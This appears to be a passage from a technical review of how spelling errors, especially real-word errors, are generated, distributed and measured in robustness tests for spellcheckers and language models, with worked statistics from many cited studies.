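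In *A note on undetected typing errors*, Peterson recommended small, topic-specific word lists so that spellcheckers would miss fewer errors. Damerau and Mays disagreed in a 1989 study that Kukich describes. They tested word lists on 22 million words of text and found that enlarging a list from 50,000 to 60,000 words stopped 1,348 false alarms and let through only 23 more errors.

Someone building a test can use a small dictionary of common words to choose replacements and a large one to check that supposed non-word errors really are non-words. Common words make better replacements, since a model may fail on "corm" just because the word is rare.

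### Why a dictionary check cannot find them

A spellchecker that looks up each word separately misses the error in "see you in five minuets", one of Kukich's examples, because all five words are in its dictionary. To detect the error, it would have to check whether "minuets" fits with the other words.

How much evidence the context provides varies. Hirst and Budanitsky (2005), in *Correcting real-word spelling errors by restoring lexical cohesion*, give examples of the main cases:

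- The grammar fails: "and them later combined on the master tape", where the writer meant "then".
- The grammar holds but the meaning fails: "my sincere hole that you will recover", for "hope".
- Both hold: "The committee is now prepared to grant your request", for "not".

No detector can find the last error from the sentence alone. A test should leave out such errors unless other text in the item reveals them.

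Spellcheckers also cause real-word errors. Hirst and Budanitsky found that a 2003 version of Microsoft Word silently changed "eyt" to "yet", although the writer might have meant "eye". It also silently changed the Afghan city of Herat to "Heart". Because the replacements are real words, a dictionary check can no longer flag them.

### Imitating a bad autocorrect

*Correcting the Autocorrect* (Shah and de Melo, 2020) generates real-word errors by making ordinary typos and then having a spellchecker replace them with the wrong words. It did this to create training data for programs that correct errors from context, because no large collection of typing errors with their corrections existed.

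#### Statistics from a small collection

The seed data is the Twitter Typo Corpus, 39,171 pairs of a misspelt word and its correction, all in lower-case English letters. Shah and de Melo counted replacements, insertions, deletions and transpositions, with a separate count for doubled letters. For replacements they estimated two probabilities, where *c* is the right letter, *c*′ the wrong one, and *f* a count:

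P(replacement | *c*) = *f*(*c* replaced) / *f*(*c*)

P(*c*′ | *c* replaced) = *f*(*c* replaced by *c*′) / *f*(*c* replaced)

If "e" occurred 10,000 times and people replaced it 50 times, 20 of them with "r", the probability of replacing "e" would be 0.5%, and the probability that the replacement was "r" would be 40%. The other operations work similarly. For an insertion, the program assigns the extra letter to whichever neighbouring letter is closer to it on the keyboard.

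Replacements, insertions and deletions made up most of the errors, while doubled letters and transpositions were fairly rare. MulTypo uses a rule to replace letters with those on neighbouring keys. "Correcting the Autocorrect" instead takes the keyboard pattern from the data, along with any errors unrelated to the keyboard.

#### From statistics to wrong words

Shah and de Melo applied the statistics to two collections of reviews, of food sold on Amazon and of films on the website IMDB. The procedure has these steps:

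1. Discard every review that contains a word missing from a large vocabulary, since it may already have a typo. This step, along with a limit on length, cut the Amazon collection from 568,454 reviews to 254,638.
2. Go through the text one character at a time. At each character, try the types of error in random order, each with its estimated probability multiplied by a weight. As soon as one occurs, move on to the next character.
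3. Give each misspelt word to Enchant, an open-source spellchecker, and take its highest-ranked suggestion that is *not* the original word.
4. Label every word as changed or unchanged, and store the original.

The weights in step 2 set the overall error rate and can make one type of error more common than it is in the Twitter corpus. With equal weights, the mix of errors follows the corpus.

Step 3 turned "this" into "htis" and then "hits", and "bought" into "booqhtt" and then "booth". If Enchant offers only one suggestion, the program accepts it even when it is the correct word, which repairs the error, as happened to "falvor" in one of the published samples. If a suggestion consists of two words, the program keeps only the longer one, so that the word count stays the same and each label still matches its word. The generator therefore can't produce split errors.

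Some of the resulting errors, such as "hits" for "this" and "enjoys" for "enjoy", could pass as human. Others are less plausible, such as "malnutrition" for "nutritional", "ah" for "have" and "saxe" for "size", and some are strings such as "th" and "ht" that few readers would call words. Forcing a wrong choice makes the errors stranger, because real autocorrect usually takes its best guess, which is often right. Shah and de Melo also made a version that always takes the best suggestion, but they didn't use it in their experiments.

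#### Detection and correction

"Correcting the Autocorrect" trained one small neural network to detect the changed words and another to correct the text. The table gives the detector's recall (the share of errors it found) and precision (the share of its flags that were right). BLEU measures how closely a text's word sequences match the original, with 1 for a perfect match.

| Reviews | Characters with an error | Words changed | Recall | Precision | BLEU before correction | BLEU after |
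|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3.75% | 15.7% | 88.7% | 93.0% | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 28.7% | 91.1% | 94.5% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Amazon | 15% | 48.3% | 93.3% | 95.6% | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| IMDB | 3.75% | 15.8% | 81.7% | 85.8% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| IMDB | 7.5% | 27.3% | 86.7% | 89.0% | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| IMDB | 15% | 42.1% | 91.1% | 91.6% | 0.18 | 0.48 |

The corrector did well on the Amazon reviews. It restored "wive herb fingers" to "with her fingers" and "malnutrition" to "nutritional", but it often left common words unchanged and missed "going hot of style". It achieved little on the film reviews at the two lower error rates. Shah and de Melo attribute this to longer texts and fewer training examples, but that doesn't explain why the text with the most errors ended up closer to the original than the text with half as many. The training may have been unstable.

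The detector's high scores come from text in which 16% to 48% of the words are wrong. Even the lowest of these rates is more than five times the error rate in most of the natural samples. At the lowest Amazon rate, a precision of 93% means that the detector wrongly flagged about one correct word in 80. If it kept the same recall and false-alarm rate on text with one error per 200 words, it would find an average of 0.9 errors and raise about 2.5 false alarms in every 200 words, so its precision would fall to 26%.

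### One error in every 200 words

Researchers at the University of Toronto had been using that lower rate since the 1990s. Hirst and Budanitsky took 500 articles from the *Wall Street Journal* and replaced one word in every 200 with a dictionary word one edit away. They did not replace names or any of 221 very common words, and they removed 19 articles in which nothing had changed. The rest contained 1,408 errors, about three per article. The essays in the ETS Spelling Corpus also contain roughly one real-word error per 200 words.

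Wilcox-O'Hearn, Hirst and Budanitsky used the same design in 2008 but allowed errors in common words too. According to the notes that the University of Toronto published with the test sets, the errors are spread evenly through the text, and running the program again will not reproduce them because it chose the replacements at random. Näther's generator avoids this problem by fixing the random seed.

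When errors are evenly spaced, almost no sentence contains two, and a corrector can exploit this by changing at most one word per sentence. Later work therefore gave each word an independent 1 in 200 chance of being replaced with an error.

Hirst and Budanitsky's detector flagged a word if no nearby word was related to it in meaning, but one was related to a word with a similar spelling. It caught "intension" in an article about politics because "intention" fitted with "policy" and "vote". It missed "flaw" written for "law", and it flagged "fox" in "a fox in the henhouse" as a misspelling of "box".

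The detector found 23% to 50% of the errors, depending on how much surrounding text it used, and only 18% to 25% of its flags were right. When it found an error, its suggestions included the right word 92% to 97% of the time. An earlier method, which flagged any three-word sequence missing from a large collection of British English, did worse. According to *Real-Word Spelling Correction using Google Web 1T n-gram with Backoff*, the earlier method corrected a third of the 31 errors in a short newspaper sample, and only 5% of its corrections were right.

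### Detection as the hard step

*Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction* (Wilcox-O'Hearn, 2014) directly tested this gap between finding and fixing errors. It used test text from Wikipedia and a trigram language model, which estimates how likely a word is from the two words before it.

In one experiment, the model received an original sentence and a version with inserted errors, and had to pick the original. It chose correctly 94.9% of the time. Comparing the two versions shows which words are in doubt, so the model did not have to detect them itself.

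In the other experiment, the program received only the altered text, and any word might be wrong. For each word, it considered every dictionary word one edit away, and it searched for the most probable sentence overall. One setting was the assumed probability that the writer had typed a given word correctly.

| Trust in the text | Errors found | Flags that were right | Found errors fixed correctly | Flags that were right with 1 error in 20 words |
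|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 18% | 94% | 69% |
| 99.5% | 59% | 38% | 96% | 87% |
| 99.95% | 41% | 61% | 98% | 95% |

With low trust, the program raised more than four false alarms for every real error it found. With high trust, it missed more than half of the errors. At every setting, it fixed nearly all the errors it found. The last column shows that the same program appears far more precise when the text has ten times as many errors.

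Suppose a 200-word text contains one real error, and one in 20 of the correct words has a neighbour to which the model gives a higher probability. The model will then report about ten correct words as errors, so most of the errors it reports are false even though it is right about 95% of words.

Many of the false alarms involved names and rare words. The program changed "Riddle" to "Middle" and "Beatty" to "Beauty", and in an article about jet engines it repeatedly changed "engines" to "engine". Many of the errors it missed were in common words, especially "and", which can appear next to almost any word.

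The part of Wilcox-O'Hearn's argument about the weakness of trigram models is no longer relevant, because a modern language model takes in the whole text and would have no trouble with the jet engines example. The arithmetic still applies to any detector. A better model raises fewer false alarms, but if one word in 200 is an error, it must wrongly flag fewer than one in 200 correct words before most of its flags are right.

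Newer correctors often keep the same structure but use a stronger model. *PERCORE* (2024), a system for Persian, hides each word in turn from a language model that uses the text on both sides. PERCORE marks the original word as an error if a similarly spelt word fits the gap better.

### How well language models notice wrong words

Recent evidence on large language models is indirect. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) reports how often GPT-4o, a Llama model and a DeepSeek model corrected different kinds of error:

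| Error | GPT-4o | Llama | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 96.0% | 94.7% | 96.2% |
| Wrong verb | 48.2% | 47.9% | 26.9% |
| Wrong noun | 41.4% | 37.9% | 22.8% |

The direction of the gap fits Wilcox-O'Hearn's argument, since a misspelling is usually easier to notice than a wrong noun. But the gap probably exaggerates the difficulty of real-word misspellings. Many of the wrong nouns are poor word choices, such as near-synonyms, with no similarly spelt alternative to point to the right answer. There may also be several acceptable corrections when the answer key lists only one or two. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

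*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested 53 models on telling correct sentences from incorrect ones in 30 languages. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Linguists wrote the sentences around difficult points of grammar and kept those on which current models did worst, so the low scores are weak evidence of how models handle everyday errors like writing "form" for "from".

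The direction of the mistakes is more informative. The trigram program with low trust flagged far too many errors, whereas the models in *M-GATE* mostly accepted faulty sentences as correct. Burkert and colleagues suggest that models learn to treat errors that are common in their training text as normal. If that extends to spelling, models would be least likely to flag the most natural real-word errors, such as "then" for "than". These errors might also be the least harmful, because a model can interpret "better then ours" correctly without detecting the wrong word.

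## How errors are shared out over a dataset

Besides rules for making each error, a generator needs rules for how many errors to insert, of which kinds, and in which items. The error mix is each kind's share of all the errors. Two tests that make errors in the same way can still give different scores if their error rates or error mixes differ.

### Fixed quotas in PERCORE

The generator behind PERCORE, the Persian spelling corrector, fixes every share in advance. The researchers drew 10,000 sentences at random from each of three sets of newspaper articles and set four parameters:

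- *E*: the share of sentences that receive an error (no sentence receives more than one)
- *D*₁: the share of errors that are one edit away from the right word, with the rest two edits away
- *β*₁: the share of errors that are non-words
- *β*₂: the share of errors that are real words

*PERCORE* sets *D*₁ to 0.8, following Damerau's count of single-edit errors. It sets *β*₁ to 0.8 and *β*₂ to 0.2, in line with earlier Persian studies. If all 30,000 sentences receive an error, the shares multiply to these counts:

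| | Non-word errors | Real-word errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edit away | 30,000 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 19,200 | 30,000 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 4,800 | 24,000 |
| Two edits away | 30,000 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 4,800 | 30,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1,200 | 6,000 |
| Total | 24,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |

To fill these quotas, the program randomly divides the chosen sentences into the four groups, then replaces a random word in each sentence with a misspelling of the kind its group requires. On average, a word is one edit away from about five other real words, but some words will have no such neighbours, and the published algorithm has no step for them.

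The counts in the table come from the paper, but they are correct only if *E* is 1, and the paper reports using values of 0.1 and 0.5. At 0.1, the 30,000 sentences contain 3,000 errors, including 600 real-word errors, the same number as in the results section. The published scores therefore seem to come from texts with a tenth or half as many errors as the table shows.

The paper treats 10% as a normal density of errors and 50% as very noisy. But these are percentages of sentences, which average about 40 words by the paper's counts. One error in every second sentence is about 1.3 errors per 100 words, fewer than in any of the English and Swedish samples of natural text described earlier. At 10%, there is about one error per 400 words.

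PERCORE's scores also changed oddly with error density. On 10,000 other sentences, where all the errors were real-word errors, its F-score for detection fell from 0.883 to 0.826 as the share of sentences with an error rose from 10% to 50%. PERCORE processes one sentence at a time, so errors in other sentences can't make it miss more. The share of its flags that are right should rise as errors become more common, as it did for Wilcox-O'Hearn's program. The paper doesn't explain why the score fell.

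### Three ways of placing errors

PERCORE's generator puts at most one error in a sentence. HELM and the Freiburg generators give each word an independent chance of an error. Other test sets have errors in only a fixed share of their items. *MultiCoNER v2* (Fetahu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a dataset for finding and classifying names in 12 languages, has inserted errors in 30% of the test sentences in seven of those languages. Each of these sentences has one error plus a random number of further errors from 0 to 3 (drawn from a Poisson distribution with λ = 1, cut off at 3), for an average of 1.94 errors.

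The table applies the three designs to 1,000 sentences of ten words each. The numbers in the last two columns are expected values.

| Errors in the sentence | One per sentence | 10% chance per word | 30% of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 349 | 700 |
| One | 1,000 | 387 | 113 |
| Two | 0 | 194 | 113 |
| Three | 0 | 57 | 56 |
| Four or more | 0 | 13 | 19 |
| Total errors | 1,000 | 1,000 | 581 |

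If each word has a 10% chance of being misspelt, ten-word sentences average one error each, the same as if every sentence were given exactly one. But about a third of them (0.9¹⁰ = 0.349) have no errors, and about a quarter have two or more.

Whether the choice of design matters depends on how the effects of errors add up. If every error does the same harm wherever it falls, the two designs give almost the same robustness drop. If a single error is enough to make a model fail, it fails on all 1,000 items with one error per sentence, but on only 651 when each word has a chance of an error. If it takes two errors to make the model fail, it fails on none of the items under the first design and 264 under the second. A researcher can check which case applies by comparing scores on items with one, two and three errors.

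Putting one error in each sentence makes the test milder on long sentences, because the error changes 10% of the words in a ten-word sentence but only 2.5% in a 40-word sentence. If each word instead has a 10% chance of an error, the expected error rate is the same for both lengths, and fewer than 2% of 40-word sentences stay clean.

Limiting each sentence to one error makes it easy to attribute a wrong answer to a particular error. But a spelling corrector can exploit the limit, as it can exploit evenly spaced errors. Wilcox-O'Hearn's example is a test set that Mays and colleagues built in 1991 from 100 newswire sentences. PERCORE relies on the same limit, since it moves on to the next sentence as soon as it has found an error. *Improving the quality of Persian clinical text* (2024) describes another corrector that can handle only one error per sentence. Its developers removed sentences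 with more than one error from a test set of natural errors, so the scores don't cover the hardest sentences. A model that answers questions gains less from the limit, since its task isn't to find errors.

#### What MultiCoNER's 30% measures

The generator for MultiCoNER chooses among six changes to a word. Four have a probability of 20% each: replacing a letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard, replacing a letter with one of similar shape, dropping a letter, and repeating a letter. Adding a letter from a neighbouring key and swapping two letters have a probability of 10% each. None of the six moves a space, and no part of the procedure is designed to produce a valid word. Chinese has separate rules.

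Which words are misspelt matters more than how they are misspelt. Outside Chinese, the generator aims 80% of its errors at names, although the collection has only about one name for every 15 words. Fetahu and colleagues made two versions of the test set, one with errors only in the names of every sentence and one with errors only in the surrounding words. XLM-RoBERTa, a standard multilingual model, scored about 9 points lower when the errors were in the names than when they were in the surrounding words. In English, its F-score was 0.42 with misspelt names and 0.48 with misspelt context.

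*SemEval-2023 Task 2* (Fetahu, Kar and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a competition in which 47 teams ran systems on this collection. Scores were on average 10 points lower on the misspelt sentences than on the clean ones. Errors in names lowered scores by 11.1 points and errors in other words by 4.3. If 80% of the errors are in names, the expected drop is 0.8 × 11.1 + 0.2 × 4.3 = 9.7 points, close to the reported average. If only 20% are in names, it is 5.7 points. These estimates are rough because many sentences contain several errors, but they suggest that targeting names caused much of the drop.

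The 10 points apply only to the misspelt sentences. Over the whole test set, 70% of which is clean, the drop would be about 3 points. The comparison also differs from the robustness drop defined earlier, because the clean and misspelt sentences are not two versions of the same text. Chance differences between the two groups hardly matter in the English data, with about 75,000 misspelt and 175,000 clean sentences, but they could be as large as the effect in a test of a few hundred items.

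#### A share of what?

The effect of an error rate depends on its unit. In PERCORE, 10% is a share of sentences, in HELM it is a chance for each word, and in the Korean test it is a share of syllables or of spaces. *Learning Robust Named Entity Recognizers From Noisy Data With Retrieval Augmentation* (Ai, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports misspelling WNUT-17, another collection for finding names, at a "noise level" of 0.1. This left only 68.9% of the collection's 101,857 tokens and 44.8% of its 3,890 names unchanged. A 10% chance per letter would explain these figures, since a four-letter word would then stay unchanged 66% of the time and an eight-letter name 43% of the time. Someone who read the level as a share of words would expect about 10% of the tokens to be misspelt, when 31.1% were.

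### Why the realised mix differs from the intended one

Kinds of error differ in how many words they fit. A generator can split most words or swap their letters, but it can write "from" for "form" only where "form" appears in the text. Whether it chooses the word or the kind of error first therefore affects how often each kind appears in the dataset.

Suppose that a builder wants 1,000 errors, 250 of each kind. Any word in the text can be split or joined to the next one, 40% of the words are on a list of common typos, and 5% are both on that list and in a confusion set. The builder could use one of three procedures:

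- Word first: pick a word, then choose evenly among the kinds that fit it.
- No retry: pick a word and a kind independently, and do nothing if they don't fit.
- Quota: pick a kind, then search for a word that fits it.

| Kind of error | Words it fits | Word first | No retry | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split error | 100% | 429 | 250 | 250 |
| Segment error | 100% | 429 | 250 | 250 |
| Common typo | 40% | 129 | 100 | 250 |
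| Real-word error | 5% | 13 | 13 | 250 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 613 | 1,000 |

Choosing the word first gives the right total but only 13 real-word errors. Without a retry, the total falls short as well, which is why HELM and the Wiki+ benchmark change fewer words than expected from their settings. Only the quota produces the intended mix, but it puts all 250 real-word errors on 5% of the text's vocabulary, so the score may depend on a few pairs such as "their" and "there". The builder also needs enough text to find 250 suitable places.

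#### When the text runs out of suitable words

In *A Comprehensive Approach to Misspelling Correction with BERT and Levenshtein Distance*, Naziri and Zeinali (2024) faced this shortage in Persian. To train a corrector, they left half of the sentences unchanged and misspelt the others. If a sentence to be misspelt contained a word that could become a real-word homophone, their program made that error 80% of the time. Otherwise it chose among keyboard errors, swapped letters and non-word homophones.

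Despite this priority, only 102,420 of about 3.2 million errors (3.2%) were real-word homophones, compared with 792,443 real-word keyboard errors. If the program made a homophone error in 80% of the sentences where it could, only about 4% of the chosen sentences contained a suitable word, so even a high probability produced few of these errors.

For their evaluation set, Naziri and Zeinali wanted 5,000 sentences with each kind of error. They reached or nearly reached that number for five of the six kinds, but found only 1,021 real-word homophones. A quota stops common kinds from crowding out rare ones, but it can't be met if the text contains too few suitable words.

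Barmina and colleagues dealt with the shortage in Danish by trying the rarest types of error first. Their program counts how many sentences each type fits, then tries them on each sentence from rarest to most common, stopping when one works. This keeps common types from using up the sentences that a rare type needs. The counts also helped the researchers decide which errors to include. A confusion between "af" and "ad", for instance, would have fitted only 18 sentences.

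This method preserves rare error types but puts each type in a different set of sentences, because a sentence that can take a rare error never receives a common one. If a model does worse on one type, the errors or the sentences containing them may be harder. A fairer comparison would use sentences that can take several types of error and make one version of each sentence per type.

#### A mix that nobody chose

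The collection of misspelt Bangla words for DPCSpell has no intended mix at all. Bijoy and colleagues took words from an online dictionary and applied their rules for 14 types of error, with tables of letters that sound alike, look alike or lie close together on a keyboard. They then used a language model to filter out errors that people were unlikely to make. They did not set the shares, which depend on how many words each rule fits and how many misspellings it produces. The table shows eight of the types and the percentage of errors that DPCSpell corrected:

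| Type of error | Number | Share | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key, Bijoy keyboard | 222,930 | 16.15% | 95.6% |
| Letter that sounds alike | 186,620 | 13.52% | 94.8% |
| Missing space | 124,895 | 9.05% | 90.1% |
| Extra letter | 124,767 | 9.04% | 99.7% |
| Swapped letters | 122,939 | 8.90% | 93.4% |
| Split, neither half valid | 111,974 | 8.11% | 94.0% |
| Split, both halves valid | 12,798 | 0.93% | 96.4% |
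| Homonym | 123 | 0.01% | 17.1% |
| All 14 types | 1,380,664 | 100% | 94.8% |

Missing spaces, extra letters and swapped letters occur almost equally often, probably because each rule fits nearly every word and the program applied it about once per word. Keyboard errors are more common because each key has several neighbours. Homonyms come from a short, separate list of pairs.

Bijoy and colleagues compared the shares with those in public Facebook comments and found similar proportions for most types. But they found errors in the comments by searching for words from their own collection. A type with 200,000 entries has far more chances to match than one with 123, so the proportions would tend to agree anyway, and the check is weak evidence that the mix is natural. They also made a balanced version in which no type exceeds 10%, which limits the most common types but adds no homonyms.

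DPCSpell scores 94.8% overall on this collection, but that average hides its failure on homonyms. They make up so little of the collection that leaving them out would raise the score by less than 0.01 points. If all 14 types of error counted equally, DPCSpell would score 89.5%, which better describes its performance on a typical type.

### What a small share costs

A kind of error with few items also has an unreliable score. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* items correctly, the standard error of its score is

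√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 50 real-word items and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points. The model's true accuracy on such items could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, and reducing it to 2 points takes 400 items in total.

The smaller an error type's share of the dataset, the larger the test must be to include enough examples of it. If real-word errors make up 5% of the items, a test needs 8,000 items to include 400 of them. If four error types have equal shares, it needs only 1,600. Real-word errors are much rarer in natural text. The Persian clinical text had 29 per 10,000 sentences, compared with 120 non-word errors, so a researcher would have to search about 138,000 sentences to find 400 real-word errors.

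DPCSpell's homonym score shows that a small group of errors can support only weak conclusions. DPCSpell corrected 17.07% of the homonym errors, while both competing systems corrected 11.38%. Those percentages correspond to 21 and 14 out of 123 pairs, so the lead is seven words. The test set was meant to contain 15% of each error type, or about 18 homonym pairs, but neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of pairs out of about 18. The researchers seem to have tested the systems on all 123 pairs, including those used in training.

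PERCORE's results have a similar weakness. With 600 real-word errors, its F-score for detecting them was 0.890, and OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0.871. If an F-score behaves roughly like an accuracy and the two results are independent, this 1.9-point lead has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so it could easily be due to chance. At the higher density, with 3,000 real-word errors if the settings held, GPT-3 led by 0.853 to 0.843. The experiment therefore doesn't establish which of them detects real-word errors better.

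#### Pairing reduces the error

The robustness drop is usually more precise than two separate scores suggest, because both versions of the test contain the same items. Items with the same result in both versions don't affect the drop. If *b* answers change from right to wrong and *c* from wrong to right, the drop is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and its standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

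Suppose a model answers 44 of 50 clean items correctly. When the same items contain spelling errors, it gets five of those 44 wrong and one of the other six right, so its score falls from 88% to 80%. This drop of 8 points has a standard error of 4.8 points, compared with 7.3 if the misspelt items had been a separate set of 50. Pairing the items makes the estimate more precise, but 50 items are still too few to show that the errors reduced accuracy.

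The formulas treat items as independent. Ten questions about the same passage, or 50 errors that all replace "their" with "there", provide less information than the same number of independent items. For real-word errors made by quota, the number of different word pairs therefore matters as much as the number of items.

#### Equal quotas and a natural average

A builder doesn't have to choose between reliable scores for each kind and a realistic overall score. Equal quotas give every kind enough items, and a weighted average can then restore any mix:

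overall drop = Σ (share of the kind in natural text × robustness drop for the kind)

If non-word errors lower a score by 2 points and real-word errors by 6, a test with equal numbers of each shows a drop of 4 points. With one real-word error for every four non-word errors, as in PERCORE's settings, the drop is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8 points. When better counts of natural errors appear, researchers can change the weights without rerunning the model.

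Comparing kinds of error works best when each item contains only one error. If an item contains two kinds, their effects may not simply add up, and a wrong answer can't be attributed to either one. A separate set of items with several errors each can test whether the effects add up.

### What a test should report

A generator's settings do not fully describe a test, because the output can differ from any of them. The actual error rate should come from comparing the original and misspelt texts word by word, and the report should give the number of errors in each item as well as the average.

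The comparison matters most when an experiment changes something else at the same time. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) compares clean prompts with prompts rewritten as if by a second-language speaker, prompts with typos, and prompts with both. It uses MulTypo at nominal rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and calculates

*δ* = (drop from rewriting + drop from typos) − drop from both

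A positive *δ* means that the two changes together do less harm than the sum of their separate effects. With MulTypo, a rewritten prompt that is longer than the original receives more typos, so *δ* would partly reflect the difference in length. Counting the changed words in each version would show whether this happened.

A report of the errors a dataset actually contains should define each kind of error as well as count it. Sperduti and Moreo note that their names for artificial misspellings are not standard in the literature. The report should also count errors by the resulting misspelling rather than the rule applied, as in Näther's generator.

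The report should give the random seed, but a seed only helps people who have the same software and source text, so publishing the misspelt text is safer. One seed also produces only one of many possible tests. *Towards a single proposal is spelling correction* uses eight versions of the same text, each with different errors, made by running a generator eight times at about one error per 20 words. Running a model on several such versions shows how much its score depends on which words are misspelt.

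The report should list protected words, including any that the builder removed before adding errors. Naziri and Zeinali deleted numbers, punctuation and Latin letters, and dropped every sentence that contained a word outside their dictionary of about 264,000 words. Their results therefore provide little evidence about text with unusual names or technical terms, even though the generator had no rule protecting such words.

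Results for each error type should include the number of items, the scores on the clean and misspelt versions of those items, and the standard error of the drop in score. For real-word errors, they should also include the number of different word pairs.

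## How real-word and non-word errors differ in their effect on understanding

With equal quotas of non-word and real-word errors, a researcher can score each type separately. The scores are likely to differ, because a non-word breaks up a familiar token but is visibly wrong, while a real-word error is a familiar token with no sign of a mistake.

### What the two mechanisms predict

Suppose a writer means "lake". One slip can produce "laek", which is not a word, and another can produce "lane", which is. How much either one matters depends on the rest of the sentence:

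| Context | Non-word error | Real-word error |
|---|---|---|
| Rich | They rowed across the *laek*. | They rowed across the *lane*. |
| Poor | They found a *laek* near the house. | They found a *lane* near the house. |

In both sentences of the top row, a careful reader can recover the intended word because people row across lakes. In the bottom row, "laek" is still obviously a mistake, but it could stand for "lake" or "leak", since swapping two adjacent letters gives either word. "Lane" fits the sentence, so the reader has no reason to look for another word.

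The noisy-channel model of spelling correction makes the difference precise. It combines how likely each word is in its context with how likely each slip is. For someone who sees "lane", the odds that the writer meant "lake" are

odds = [P(lake | context) / P(lane | context)] × [P(typing "lane" | lake) / P(typing "lane" | lane)]

Suppose people who mean "lake" type "lane" once in 10,000 times, and people who mean "lane" nearly always type it correctly. A reader who sees "lane" should then guess "lake" only if the context makes "lake" more than 10,000 times as likely as "lane". "They rowed across the" might do that, but "They found a" would not. "Laek" has no such threshold, because nobody means to write it. The reader only has to choose between "lake" and "leak", and even a weak hint from the context is enough.

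Real-word errors should therefore do more harm than non-words when the context is poor. When the context is rich, both should do little harm, and non-words should interfere mainly by producing unfamiliar tokens, which *Broken Tokens?* found that instruction-tuned models often tolerate. The threshold also depends on the surrounding text. If every third word is misspelt, a slip rate of 1 in 10,000 is clearly too low for this writer, and a reader should be quicker to doubt "lane". A single real-word error in otherwise clean text should be the hardest to catch. These predictions assume an ideal reader, and language models may do worse.

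Older work confirms that real-word errors can distort how a program interprets a sentence. In *Investigating the Effects of Word Substitution Errors on Sentence Embeddings*, Voleti, Liss and Berisha (2018) imitated speech recognition errors by replacing words with others of similar sound and meaning. For example, "Obama holds out over Syria strike" became "Obama helps out every Sharia strike". They tested six ways of representing a sentence as numbers and compared the resulting similarity scores with human ratings. With 30% of the words replaced, the correlation fell to between 68% and 74% of its value on clean text. The experiment did not include non-word errors for comparison.

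### Typing errors and homophones in Japanese

Japanese writers usually type the sound of a word in Roman letters, and a program called an input method editor (IME) converts it into Japanese characters. They can hit the wrong key, or type correctly but accept the wrong conversion. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) compared two kinds of typing error with three kinds of IME error in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*. They gave 11 models, with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters, 384 four-choice questions from three Japanese test sets. They put errors in 10% of the eligible words or characters in each question, with at least one per question, and left the answer options free of errors.

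| Error | Example | Valid wrong word? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 60.9% |
| Swapped keys | "sanak" for "sanka" gives 三亜k, not 参加 (participation) | Usually not | 56.2% |
| Wrong key | "nosetu" for "noseru" gives の節, not 乗せる (place on) | Usually not | 54.2% |
| Homophone | 酸化 (oxidation) for 参加, both pronounced "sanka" | Yes | 60.5% |
| English typed in Japanese mode | みねcらft for "minecraft" | No | 60.9% |
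| Wide characters | ＡＩ for AI | No, the same word | 61.0% |

Of the three input-method errors, only homophones reliably produce a valid wrong word. They lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, compared with 4.7 for swapped keys and 6.7 for wrong keys. In one question about Nintendo controllers, "as of 2024" became something like "2024 original sin", because the Japanese words for "currently" and "original sin" sound the same. The model still answered correctly, as one would expect when the rest of the question makes the topic clear.

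These figures may overstate how much milder real-word errors are than non-words, because the comparison is unequal. The homophones came from preset lists, so they could affect far fewer words than typing errors could. Mibayashi and Ohshima also don't report how many errors of each type the questions received. On JCommonsenseQA, one of the three test sets, homophones never changed a model's score by more than one question out of 128, whereas the two typing errors lowered the average score by about 11 and 12 points. Either very few of those questions contained a homophone error or the errors fell on words that didn't matter.

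A wrong key also changes more of the text in Japanese than in English. An English typo usually leaves most of the letters in place, but a Japanese input method editor (IME) converts the whole mistyped string. In one question, the word for "independent" became 度区利tうs.

English words typed in Japanese mode give the best reason to doubt that whether a misspelling is a real word explains the results. Strings such as たnh for "tanh" are as garbled as any typo, yet average accuracy did not change, so these non-words did as little harm as homophones. One model gained 2.9 points, and the average for the other models fell by about a third of a point. The model that improved gained even more from wide characters, which hardly alter the text, so its gains are probably noise. Homophones and Japanese-mode errors can each affect only certain words, so the number and importance of the changed words may explain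 more of the results than whether the misspellings are real words.

### Errors without a signal in scanned text

The usual measure of how well a program reads scanned text is the character error rate, the number of wrong characters divided by the length of the text. It gives "strategicallv" for "strategically" the same weight as "ACFD" for the agency "AGFD", although readers can repair only the first. In *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, Nguyen and Zang (2026) instead weighted each wrong character by its severity. They ran seven reading programs on 25 datasets in 16 languages and had a language model rate the resulting 61 million edits on five levels:

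| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cosmetic | "3pM" for "3pm" |
| 1 | A non-word that the context corrects | "imbroving" for "improving" |
| 2 | A valid word that looks odd in context | "turn lift" for "turn left" |
| 3 | A visible error with no way to recover the original | "23th floor" for "13th floor" |
| 4 | Reads perfectly but is false | "8pm" for "3pm" |

If *p*ₖ is the probability that the rating model gives to level *k*, the severity of an edit is

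severity = Σ (*k*/4) × *p*ₖ

If the model gives an edit an 80% probability of being level 1 and a 20% probability of being level 2, the edit's severity is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. "Strategicallv" scored 0.25, and human readers gave it 0.20.

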